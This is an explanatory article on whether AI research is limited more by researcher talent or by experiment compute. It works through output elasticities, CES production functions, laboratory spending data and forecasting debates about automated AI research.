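# Is AI research limited by talent or by computing power? The two regimes and the evidence that would tell them apart

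## How AI research turns ideas and computing power into better models

AI research has two main inputs, research labour and compute. Research labour is the thinking, coding and analysis that lead to better ways of building models, and it comes from people and, increasingly, AI systems. Compute is computing power, usually measured in arithmetic operations performed or hours of use of a specialised chip. Frontier laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train models that are among the most capable of their time, spend heavily on both. Researchers and forecasters disagree about which input limits progress more, and the answer affects how fast AI may improve once AI systems can do most of the research labour themselves.

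A model is a very large set of numbers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A computer sets these numbers during a training run. It feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Later stages of training reward the model for completing tasks. A company can get a better model by making the run bigger, which takes more chips, or by changing the method, which takes an idea and a way to test it.

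### One idea's path through a laboratory

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn faster if it encoded the position of each word in a sentence differently. The idea may come from a published paper, an odd result in last month's runs, or some algebra. Computing power helps little at this stage. The scarce resource is research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are likely to work before testing them. Good taste saves compute later because researchers test fewer bad ideas.

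A person or an AI coding system then turns the idea into a program. The code change may be short, but it has to fit into software that spreads a training run over many chips, and a small bug can make a good idea look bad. This step is still mostly labour, because checking whether the program runs at all takes only a few minutes on a few chips.

For the first real test, the researcher trains two small models that are identical except for the change, using the same data, and compares their errors. The chips do the arithmetic, but the researcher has to judge what counts as a fair comparison. The new method may work best with a different learning rate (how much the model's numbers shift at each training step), so a fair test can require training a dozen versions of each model. Two runs of the same program from different random starting points also end with slightly different errors, so the researcher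 has to repeat the test if the improvement is no bigger than that difference.

A gain in a small model may vanish in a large one, though how often this happens is disputed. The team therefore repeats the comparison at larger and larger sizes, plots error against compute with and without the change, and extends both lines to the size of the model it plans to build. Researchers often call these trials "derisking runs". The compute they need grows quickly. If a team tests at four sizes, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and the smallest test uses 1 unit, the series uses 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 units, and the largest test accounts for 90 per cent of the total. The researcher's work grows much less, since the code already exists and the fourth analysis is much like the first, so labour matters most early in an idea's development and compute matters most late.

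An idea that survives testing is combined with many other changes in the final training run, which produces the model a company releases. People choose the combination, because two changes that each help alone can interfere with one another, and they watch the run for hardware faults and sudden jumps in the error. The run now takes enormous computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At the lowest price Epoch AI considered, $1.50 per chip-hour, even the bottom of both ranges comes to about $130 million, so it is expensive to discover during the final run that an idea does not work.

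Researchers then draw new ideas from the finished model and the records of every run, and the cycle starts again. A laboratory runs many such cycles at once on one shared pool of chips. When compute is short, researchers queue for test runs, so the shortage is easy to notice. A shortage of good ideas is harder to see from outside, because the laboratory can keep its chips just as busy on mediocre ones.

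### Experiments, final runs and users

The path above involves two kinds of compute that public discussion often lumps together. Laboratories use experiment compute to test research ideas and training compute for the run that produces a given model. They also use inference compute to generate answers for users.

Epoch AI estimated from press reports of documents OpenAI had shown to investors that the company spent $1.8 billion on compute for inference and about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Outsiders do not know where OpenAI draws the line between "training" and "research", so Epoch AI could not use the company's own categories to split the second figure. Instead, it estimated the cost of the final training runs model by model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts that cost at roughly $500 million, or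 9.6 per cent of the research and development total. About 7 per cent of OpenAI's compute spending that year therefore went to the final runs of released models, 26 per cent to serving users, and the remaining two thirds to other research and development.

That remainder is mostly undisclosed. It includes experiments at various scales, the generation of synthetic data (text that one model writes so that another can learn from it) and the training of models that the company never releases. Experiment compute is thus a large part of it, though no outsider can say exactly how large. Denain and Wu found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that had published accounts before going public. Final runs took 22.6 per cent of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. The shares of computation probably differ from these shares of spending, because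 chips that run experiments are idle more often, between runs, after crashes and during debugging. A dollar spent on experiments therefore tends to buy fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final run.

More recent figures from Anthropic also show more compute spending on research than on serving customers. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and an estimated share of less than a third on serving customers. Much the same chips can be used for research, development and serving customers, so researchers cannot use the chip time that a company sells to its users. This is one reason a company with billions of dollars' worth of chips may still ration experiments.

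### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

When the research cycle works, it produces algorithmic progress, which means better methods that let a model reach the same ability with less training compute. For example, a laboratory might need 100 units of training compute to reach a certain test score in January, but only 25 units by December because its researchers have found better methods. Its training would then be four times as efficient.

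Over the same year the laboratory has also bought chips, and it can now do a training run of 300 units. Its effective compute is the training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency, or 300 × 4 = 1,200 units. With January's methods, the laboratory would have needed 1,200 units to build the same model. Effective compute has risen twelvefold over the year, threefold from the chips and fourfold from the research. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) applies the same multiplication to the whole field. Its best guesses are a factor of 3.5 for yearly growth in training compute and 4.5 for yearly gains from methods, for a total of about 16, though estimates of the gain from methods vary widely.

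Using a single number implies that a better method saves compute by the same factor at every size of run, but some methods save more in large runs. The number also works poorly for new abilities. If the old methods could not have produced a skill with any affordable amount of compute, there is no earlier compute figure to compare with the new one. OpenAI's 2020 analysis *AI and Efficiency* acknowledges this limitation and suggests that new abilities generally reflect more conceptual progress than later reductions in the compute needed to achieve them.

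A post in Epoch AI's newsletter argues that "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer, since most of the measured gains may come from better training data. Some work on data resembles other research, in that a person writes a clever filter and every later run benefits. Redwood Research separates this from buying data or paying large numbers of people to build practice tasks for models, which takes money more than ideas and can continue as long as the money lasts. Data acquired this way is a third input, which a debate about talent and compute can easily overlook.

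Compute savings also help further research. If a model of a given ability takes a quarter of the compute it used to, the laboratory can run up to four times as many experiments on models of that ability with the same chips. OpenAI compared this effect to having more compute. The benefit shrinks if the final runs keep growing and the experiments must grow with them to remain a reliable guide.

### Why forecasters care

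Once an AI system can do a researcher's job, a company can run many copies of it day and night, but chips come from factories that take years to build. Research labour could therefore become almost unlimited while chips stay scarce. If laboratories are short mainly of ideas, code and analysis, progress could then speed up enormously. Epoch AI describes a loop that some forecasters expect, called a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI methods, and the better methods yield more capable or more numerous AI systems, which improve the methods further. If laboratories are short mainly of test runs, a thousand automated researchers would propose far more changes than the chips could test, and they would help mainly by choosing their tests better. They would also need chips to run on. Epoch AI calls the case for a computing bottleneck suggestive and the evidence behind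 it shaky.

Companies have begun to stake money on the outcome. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the document Anthropic filed before its planned sale of shares, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI. Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

### How the question arose

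The modern form of the argument dates from about 2018, when OpenAI began to measure the inputs to AI progress. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) covered the largest training runs from AlexNet, an image-recognition network built in 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. The compute used in these runs doubled every 3.4 months and grew more than 300,000-fold. It would have grown sevenfold at the pace of Moore's law, the trend by which chips improved twofold about every two years. Before 2012, the compute used in AI training had roughly followed that slower trend for half a century.

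The analysis named three drivers of progress, algorithms, data and compute, and concentrated on compute because it was the easiest to count. It described compute as often complementary to better algorithms, and an appendix covered recent results that had needed only modest amounts of compute. Danny Hernandez, who worked on the study, said in an interview that the trend did not make clear whether compute mattered more than the other factors (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020, *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*). Hernandez also suggested that compute had grown first because the world was already full of chips doing other work, such as running video games. Their owners could switch them to AI quickly, while a new researcher needs years to finish a doctorate.

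*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, May 2020) measured progress in methods by tracking the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, a halving every 16 months. Moore's law alone would have cut the cost 11-fold over the same period. If hardware had kept to that trend, the two gains together would have cut the cost of training an AlexNet-level model by a factor of about 480. Savings came faster on some other tasks. According to OpenAI, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, surpassed a translation system from three years earlier with 61 times less training compute.

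The figures 300,000 and 44 measure different things, so the larger one does not show that computing power contributed more to progress. The first describes how much more computing power companies were willing and able to use in their largest training runs, on tasks that grew harder each year. The second describes the fall in the computing power needed for one old task. The growth behind the first figure also proved hard to sustain. A later forum post, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, counted less than one doubling in the largest runs between 2018 and 2021, when the trend would have produced about ten. Even so, many people still attributed most of the progress to scale. *AI and Compute*, from CSET, a research centre on security and technology, held that a new leading model more often owed its place to a larger network and more powerful computers than to any conceptual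 advance.

Both of OpenAI's studies counted only the compute used in the run that produced each model, not the experiments that came before it or the people who designed them. The studies don't measure how much faster research would go with a little more of one input while the other stayed the same, which is what a laboratory needs to know when deciding whether to hire another team or rent more chips.

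## What it means for talent or compute to dominate research

Economists define an output elasticity as the percentage by which output rises when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) describes AI research as a network of such elasticities. For the question of talent versus compute, the output is the pace of algorithmic progress, and the inputs are research labour and experiment compute.

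### The two regimes and the ground between them

Suppose a laboratory would improve its methods 6 per cent faster if it added 10 per cent to its research labour and kept its compute fixed, but only 3 per cent faster if it added 10 per cent to its experiment compute and kept its labour fixed. The elasticity of its rate of improvement is then about 0.6 for labour and 0.3 for compute, so the laboratory is in a talent-dominated regime. If the elasticities were reversed, the regime would be compute-dominated.

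The definition compares equal percentage increases in labour and compute, which can cost very different amounts. Imagine that a laboratory spends $1 billion a year on researchers and $4 billion on chips for experiments, with elasticities of 0.4 for labour and 0.6 for compute. Compute dominates under the definition, but one per cent more labour costs $10 million and speeds up progress by 0.4 per cent, while one per cent more compute costs $40 million and speeds it up by 0.6 per cent. A dollar spent on hiring therefore speeds up progress more than twice as much as a dollar spent on chips. A manager in this laboratory could rightly ask for people before chips, so such a request doesn't prove that talent dominates.

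The elasticities also describe only small changes from the laboratory's current position. A tenfold increase in staff could turn a talent-dominated laboratory into a compute-dominated one, because the new people would all want to run tests. The definition covers only research, not the bigger final training runs that more chips also allow. Someone who credits AI's progress to compute may be thinking of those runs, and could be right about them even if talent dominates research.

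Neither input dominates when the two elasticities are nearly equal. Both might be substantial, so that a little more of either input helps. Both might also be close to zero, because the inputs are well matched and more of one adds little without more of the other. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a forum post, illustrates the matched case with a wheat field. With 100 times less water, the farmer grows far less wheat, but 100 times more water adds little to the harvest because the amount of land is the same. A laboratory in that position would gain little from more people or more chips alone, but a lot from more of both.

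The post argues that AI research probably isn't at such a point, because research compute grew more than ten-million-fold between AlexNet and 2025 and a narrow balance would be unlikely to last through that much growth. A reader replied that the scarce input might be experiments close in size to the largest models, and that the number of these had not grown in the same way because the largest models had grown too.

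Sometimes research is limited by steps that must happen in sequence, rather than by people or chips. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of engineers could do it with today's tools, because they have to find, build and test improvements in sequence. Similarly, extra chips let a laboratory run more training experiments at once, but some computations in each experiment must wait for earlier ones to finish.

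### Three claims that sound alike

"Compute is the bottleneck" can mean that more compute would help most now, that growth in compute explains most past progress, or that no amount of labour could make up for a lack of compute. People often argue for one of these with evidence for another. The two regimes concern only what would help most now.

An input's contribution to past progress depends on its elasticity and on how much it grew, so an input with a small elasticity can explain most past progress if it grew fast enough. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) found that this was true of compute in about five decades of data. They put the elasticity of AI research output at 0.8 for labour and 0.2 for compute, so 10 per cent more people would raise output about four times as much as 10 per cent more computing power. But computing power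 doubled roughly every two years, or five times a decade. At an elasticity of 0.2, five doublings of compute double output once, which is about how much AI papers and patents grew per decade. Douglas and Verstyuk therefore call Moore's law the primary driver of progress, and they also call for more highly skilled researchers.

Their elasticities are weak evidence about a frontier laboratory in 2026, because they come from the share of income that goes to employees across the whole American research and development industry, and assume that competitive markets pay each input according to its contribution. The arithmetic is still useful because it shows that the main driver of progress can change when growth rates change, even if the elasticities stay the same. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025,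 and that the supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. With elasticities of 0.8 for labour and 0.2 for compute, labour would account for 70 to 80 per cent of the recent progress that these two inputs produced together, whereas compute would be the main driver over the longer history.

Whether one input can replace the other concerns large changes in either. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies about a scenario in which each employee is replaced by 30 digital copies that think 30 times faster than a human. Labour rises 900-fold, and the report concludes that compute for experiments would then probably be a bottleneck. This may well be true even of a laboratory that is short of people today. If half its chips are idle because nobody has time to prepare experiments, its best option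 is to hire until all the chips are in use.

Labour's ability to replace compute is also a matter of degree. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, another forum post, considers the maximum pace that progress would approach if labour grew without limit while compute stayed fixed. If that maximum were 100 times today's pace, compute would be irreplaceable in the strict sense, because no number of AI researchers, however clever, could push progress beyond it. Labour alone could still transform the field. If the maximum were only twice today's pace, automating research would have a much smaller effect.

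Estimates of how easily labour can replace compute have so far been contradictory. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, the two inputs are strong substitutes. In an alternative model, which accounts for the growing compute that frontier experiments require, they are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution near zero.

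### Why trial and error is not a third input

Some accounts attribute AI progress to trial and error. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes big new ideas arriving years apart, while in between, researchers make a model larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. In this kind of research, people can judge few ideas without testing them. Either talent or compute could be the limit, because every trial needs someone to prepare it and interpret the result, as well as a computer to run it.

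Computing time can limit research that proceeds by trial and error. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) describes an experiment by Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, who set an AI agent to improve the program that trains a small language model. The agent repeatedly changed the program, ran it for a fixed time and checked the result. In two days it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together made the training of a somewhat larger model 11 per cent faster. Labour was not scarce, because the agent could work without rest. At about four minutes per experiment, the length of the test probably set the pace. Karpathy's proposed next step was to have many agents explore in parallel, which would take more chips.

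Research can also be short of labour. Anthropic reports that a routine software upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Its AI model Claude tried one setting after another until it found the cause, an obscure debugging option. This took about two hours instead of the two to three days such a diagnosis would normally take. The trials were quick, and most of the time saved came from doing a person's part of the work faster.

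The forum post *You can't skip exploration* divides research output into the number of experiments, how much researchers learn from each, and how well they choose them. Trial and error relies on the number of experiments, which can be increased by adding either staff or chips. Learning from experiments and choosing them well depend on judgement, so research taste matters even in a field where nobody can predict much.

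How much computing power matters depends on how often promising ideas work. In an example from an online discussion, a researcher called Alice thinks it is hard to come up with something that works, but that an idea that looks right usually is. Another, Bob, thinks promising ideas are common and most of them fail. Suppose Alice has one idea a month with an 80 per cent chance of success, and Bob has 40 with a 5 per cent chance each. If each can run 40 tests a month, Bob can expect two successes and Alice 0.8. If each can run only ten, Bob can expect 0.5 and Alice still 0.8.

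Alice will therefore tend to see a shortage of ideas and Bob a shortage of compute. But what each of them actually lacks also depends on how much compute a test needs and how quickly programmers can prepare it. If Alice's single test needs half the company's chips for a month, she will be waiting for compute. If Bob has plenty of chips but his two programmers can prepare only five tests a month, he needs more programmers.

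### Ideas, tests and successes

In Bob's kind of research, suppose the staff propose 40 ideas a month, the cluster (the laboratory's pool of chips) can test 20, and 5 per cent of tested ideas work. The laboratory then gets one success a month. In general, the number of successes is the hit rate multiplied by the number of ideas proposed or the number the cluster can test, whichever is smaller.

Suppose a lab's staff produce 40 ideas, its cluster can test 20 of them, and one works. Doubling the compute allows 40 tests and gives two successes. Doubling the headcount gives 80 ideas, but the cluster still tests 20 and one still works. If the staff instead choose better ideas to test and the hit rate doubles, the lab gets two successes with the same people and chips.

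If staff are the limit instead, they propose only ten ideas a month, and half of the cluster's 20 test slots are empty. The laboratory gets one success every two months. More compute would not increase output, but doubling either the headcount or the hit rate would double it. The table also includes a balanced laboratory with 20 ideas and 20 tests, where neither more staff nor more compute helps on its own.

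| Successes per month | 40 ideas, 20 tests | 20 ideas, 20 tests | 10 ideas, 20 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Double the compute | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Double the headcount | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Double the hit rate | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Double compute and headcount | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Better judgement helps in every column. In the first, compute matters clearly more than headcount but only about as much as judgement, so talent matters less than compute only if "talent" means the number of researchers. Anyone who assigns a laboratory to a regime therefore has to say which kind of talent they mean. It is also odd to compare doubling judgement with doubling chips, because chips have a price, whereas *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* argues that AI companies effectively cannot pay more to get much better employees.

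The zero return to headcount in the first column assumes that staff cannot tell good ideas from bad ones before testing and pick 20 of the 40 at random. On average, two of the 40 ideas work, and a random choice finds one of them. A perfect judge would find both, for a hit rate of 10 per cent, and any further gain would have to come from a better or larger pool. Extra people are therefore worth more to a laboratory that can sort their ideas. If headcount doubled, the 80 ideas would include four that work on average, and a perfect judge would find all four with the same 20 tests.

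The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which predicts when AI will automate AI research, treats coding and research taste as separate skills. Automating coding lets a laboratory set up experiments faster, while automating taste helps it choose better research directions and experiments and learn more from the results. In the model, further gains in coding matter less as compute for experiments becomes scarce, but gains in taste can keep progress accelerating if they outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

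Anthropic has tried to measure one part of research taste. Its staff collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour. They showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each answer with what the researcher had done. It preferred the answers of Anthropic's best model of November 2025 51 per cent of the time, and those of its best model of April 2026 64 per cent of the time. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human choice left room for improvement, so the scores do not show that the models have better judgement than its researchers in general. The rise between the two models is more informative, because it suggests that a laboratory can gain judgement without hiring anyone.

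### Hard cases

Alice might argue that a laboratory given a textbook from the future could use its methods to train a far better model straight away, so the laboratory must be limited by ideas. Cunningham and colleagues report that better methods made it 700 times cheaper between 2019 and 2026 to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. If researchers in 2019 had had a textbook from 2026, they could have made much of that saving at once, on the chips they already owned.

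This shows how valuable the knowledge was, but not whether talent or compute produced it. The textbook would contain the results of seven years of experiments as well as seven years of thought. The field's regime depends on how much of the book a group of brilliant people could have written without running any experiments. If it consisted mainly of arguments that a clever reader could have worked out in 2019, better researchers would have produced it years earlier. But researchers in 2019 would have needed to run the experiments if the book mostly recorded which settings and combinations happened to work.

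Whether a thousand average researchers or ten excellent ones produce more also depends on how much compute they have. Suppose the thousand propose 400 ideas a month, of which 5 per cent work, and the ten propose 20, of which 20 per cent work. If the cluster can run 20 tests a month, the large group produces one success and the small group four. If it can run 400, the large group produces 20 and the small group still four. The small group does better when compute is scarce, so a company that competes fiercely for star researchers may be doing so because it is short of chips.

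The thousand would also duplicate some of one another's work. Trammell points out that two teams that make the same discovery produce no more than one would, so extra researchers help only as far as they can divide the work into different useful tasks. Copies of an AI system may share blind spots. Trammell suggests that one Einstein and one Bohr may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins would have.

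The slow-corporations post tries to gauge the value of labour by comparing three imaginary companies with the same total compute, equivalent to running one H100 chip for 10 million years. NormalCorp has 4,000 researchers and a year to work. SlowCorp has 800 researchers, none better than today's median at a frontier company, and one week. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 researchers as good as the world's best hundred, and 50 years. The post guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's week, and that AutomatedCorp would make progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp. It argues that readers who share the first guess should expect AutomatedCorp to have a similar advantage over NormalCorp.

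These are guesses, and the comparison changes the number of researchers, their quality and their time at once, so it cannot show which matters. The post also concedes that a company's best researchers matter more than the median one. SlowCorp loses its best people, whereas AutomatedCorp mostly raises everyone else to their level, and that gain may be smaller than SlowCorp's loss.

A single laboratory can contain both regimes. One team may be testing small changes to the company's largest model, which requires very large runs but little staff time, while another explores unfamiliar designs in tiny models, which is mostly thought and programming. Suppose the first team has 40 ideas a month and the second has ten, each team can run 20 tests a month, and 5 per cent of tested ideas work. Together they produce 1.5 successes a month. The first team needs chips and the second needs people. If managers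 move the second team's ten idle test slots to the first, the total rises to two without hiring anyone or buying chips. The laboratory now has 50 ideas for 40 tests, so it is short of compute overall. In practice the transfer would achieve less, because the chips for ten tiny tests may not be enough for even one large test.

The teams' results also have to work together. Cunningham and colleagues consider a model whose training depends on two necessary processes, with compute requirements that add up. If each process takes 50 units of compute and one team cuts its share tenfold, the total falls from 100 units to 55, so training becomes only about 1.8 times more efficient. Even if that process needed no compute, the total would only halve. After that, the laboratory's pace depends on the other process's team, and on whether that team lacks chips or a good idea.

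## How the two inputs combine

Output elasticities describe only the effects of small changes in labour or compute. AI could multiply research labour by ten or a thousand while the stock of chips barely grows, so forecasting the result requires a formula that also covers large changes. Most people in this debate use the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function, which economists developed to describe how firms combine workers and machines.

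### The formula and its special cases

In one common notation, the function is

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, each as a multiple of its level today. Doubling both inputs doubles the pace. The weight α lies between 0 and 1. At today's inputs, it equals the output elasticity of compute, and 1 − α equals that of labour. A laboratory with α = 0.7 is therefore in a compute-dominated regime, and one with α = 0.3 is in a talent-dominated regime. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. Some papers give ρ instead, which determines σ. For example, a ρ of −0.4 means a σ of about 0.71.

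When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. In the extreme case of perfect substitutes, the pace is the weighted average αK + (1 − α)L, so a fixed quantity of chips could always replace one researcher.

The formula is undefined at σ = 1, because ρ is then zero and the exponent is 1/ρ. As σ approaches 1, however, the pace approaches K^α × L^(1 − α), which economists call the Cobb–Douglas function. In that function, one per cent more labour raises the pace by the same percentage however much labour there already is.

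When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements. With compute fixed, extra labour helps less and less, and the pace approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ). At σ = 0, the laboratory needs its inputs in fixed proportions, and the pace equals the smaller of K and L. A laboratory with 20 ideas a month and capacity for 20 tests is an example.

Suppose the two inputs have equal weights (α = 0.5) and labour grows tenfold while compute stays the same. At σ = 2, ρ is 0.5, so the bracket equals 0.5 + 0.5 × √10, or about 2.08, and squaring it gives about 4.3 times today's pace. At σ = 1, the result is √10, or about 3.2, times today's pace, and at σ = 0.71 it is about 2.4 times. If the inputs must be used in fixed proportions, the pace does not rise.

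| Pace of progress, compute fixed | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 0.71 | Fixed proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour × 2 | 1.46 | 1.41 | 1.40 | 1.38 | 1 |
| Labour × 10 | 4.33 | 3.16 | 2.77 | 2.45 | 1 |
| Labour × 100 | 30 | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 | 1 |
| Labour × 1,000 | 266 | 32 | 10 | 4.9 | 1 |
| Unlimited labour | no ceiling | no ceiling | 32 | 5.7 | 1 |

At σ = 0.71, no amount of labour makes progress more than about 5.7 times as fast as today, and a thousandfold increase brings it most of the way to that limit. In the top row, where labour only doubles, the first four columns are within about six per cent of one another. It would therefore be hard to tell from a doubling of labour alone whether the ceiling was 5.7, 32 or absent.

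In those four columns, the laboratory starts with elasticities of 0.5 for both labour and compute, so neither input dominates. After labour grows tenfold, its elasticity is 0.76 at σ = 2, which makes the laboratory talent-dominated, and 0.28 at σ = 0.71, which makes it compute-dominated. At σ = 1, labour's elasticity stays at 0.5. A manager can use the output elasticities to see which input matters more now, and σ to work out how a large change in one input will alter that answer.

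The starting value of α matters as much as σ. With σ at 0.71, unlimited labour could speed up a talent-dominated laboratory (α = 0.3) about 20 times, but a compute-dominated one (α = 0.7) only about 2.4 times. A forecast of what automated researchers would achieve therefore needs both α and σ.

### Whether AI research resembles manufacturing

Nobody has a good measurement of σ for AI research, so much of the dispute is about where to take a value from. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* takes it from other industries. It starts from the claim that researchers need experimental data as well as thought. Of the kinds of software Epoch AI compared, AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress in methods, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but, as Epoch AI acknowledges, it doesn't show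 how far thought could replace them.

The article draws on evidence from the rest of the economy, where inputs are often complements. It cites a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval, which estimated σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing at about 0.7. If AI research were similar, and its inputs had equal weights, a thousand times more labour would speed it up less than fivefold. Epoch AI concludes that an acceleration driven by software alone would end before methods became ten times more efficient. After that, companies would have to get more chips.

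The article also points out that researchers have already automated much of their programming, first with shared software libraries and later with language models, yet science did not speed up dramatically. This is weak evidence about compute, because the remaining human tasks could also have held science back. Epoch AI concedes that all its evidence is of low quality and that σ in AI research could be 1 or higher. It treats manufacturing as the default until better data are available.

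Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, disputes that default in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. Economists' estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15. If the two inputs are weighted equally, those estimates imply a ceiling between about 2 and 100 times today's pace. Davidson thinks a ceiling below 10 is implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so he expects ρ to be between −0.2 and 0, which is equivalent to σ between 0.83 and 1.

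Part of the case is that the manufacturing estimates typically come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas automated research could raise it by several orders of magnitude. A twofold change is too small to indicate much about the ceiling, as the table's top row shows. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not of cleverer or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers. Their median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one rather than its median one.

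Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods, when firms have more time to adapt. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms cannot use a sudden influx of workers well until they have invented new ways of producing things. A factory may need years for this, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their own work in days or weeks. They could also choose whichever route to better AI needed the least compute, such as improving the software around an existing model, so compute would stop them only if it limited every route.

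These are good reasons to distrust the figure of 0.7, but they don't establish a range of 0.83 to 1. Davidson gets that range by judging how fast progress could go and working back to σ, so it is only as reliable as the judgement about speed. That judgement draws on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, such as run smaller tests, improve designs and stop bad runs early. Davidson admits that a sceptic who believes these savings would add up to a factor of five can keep the lower σ without contradiction.

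The two sides also disagree less about the near future than their conclusions suggest. A tenfold increase in labour speeds up progress 2.8 times if σ is 0.83 and 2.45 times if σ is 0.71. The gap becomes large only when labour has grown by a factor of thousands. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that, at some point, effective training compute will rise 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware.

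### Cheaper chips and near-frontier experiments

Critics of strong complementarity also test the formula against how laboratories spend money. A company that minimises the cost of a given amount of research will use more compute per researcher as chips get cheaper. If the price of compute falls by one per cent relative to wages, the company will use about σ per cent more compute per researcher.

If a company splits its research budget evenly between staff and chips, and chips then become ten times cheaper relative to staff, the new split depends on σ. At σ = 0.71, the company buys about five times as much compute per researcher at a tenth of the relative price, so compute's share of the budget falls from 50 to 34 per cent. At σ = 1 the share stays at 50 per cent, and at σ = 2 it rises to 91 per cent. Computing has become much cheaper over the past decade and researchers' pay has risen, so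 strong complementarity implies that compute's share of laboratories' spending should have fallen, which critics consider plainly false.

The ten-million-fold growth in research compute since AlexNet causes a similar problem. If compute and research labour mattered equally at the start of that period, and labour has since grown a thousandfold, then at σ = 0.71 the elasticity of compute would have fallen to about 0.02. One per cent more compute would now add almost nothing to progress, which is hard to reconcile with researchers' demand for more chips.

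Defenders of the bottleneck reply that what counts is the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs, rather than compute itself. Whitfill and Wu write the number of such near-frontier experiments as

E = xK/T,

where K is now the amount of research compute, T is the compute of the frontier training run, and x says how much researchers save by extrapolating from smaller runs. Suppose a laboratory has 500 units of research compute and its largest training run takes 100. It can afford five full-size experiments, or 500 if a test at one per cent of full size is good enough. If both research compute and the largest run grow tenfold, it can still afford only 500.

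This version avoids both objections. Near-frontier experiments have become more expensive as models have grown, even though each operation has become cheaper. A lab that needs these experiments must therefore spend more and more on compute to keep running the same number. The number of experiments also hasn't grown ten-million-fold, so compute hasn't necessarily become less important. The choice between the two versions also explains why Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ contradict each other.

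Davidson answers that if near-frontier experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past decade. The largest training runs have grown faster than the world's total supply of AI compute, so the number of such experiments that the world could run has fallen considerably. But the world total may be the wrong count, since companies do not share most of their results. A single company can keep running the same number of trials while the world total falls. If it raises its spending on a final run from $1 million to $100 million, for example, it can still spend half as much again on 500 trials, each a thousandth the size of the final run.

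The number of useful experiments also depends on x, which research can change. If AI researchers learned to extrapolate reliably from runs ten times smaller, they could run ten times as many useful experiments on the same chips. They could also aim for a smaller final model and run many more tests near its size, but this would leave some of the company's training compute unused. Neither option helps if the ability they want to study does not appear in small models.

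### A company of slow researchers

A simpler version of the SlowCorp comparison also bears on σ. In it, a company has all of OpenAI's chips, but its employees think ten times more slowly and its best researcher is about as good as OpenAI's median one. Many people first guess that this company would progress perhaps ten times more slowly than OpenAI. By symmetry, the argument goes, a company whose staff think ten times faster than OpenAI's and are all as good as OpenAI's best researchers should progress about ten times faster. It would be a strange coincidence if extra labour stopped being useful at exactly the level that human companies have reached.

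In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) briefly make this argument. They expect that progress would slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers, or if today's researchers worked at a tenth of their speed, and they use this to show why automation could speed up progress substantially.

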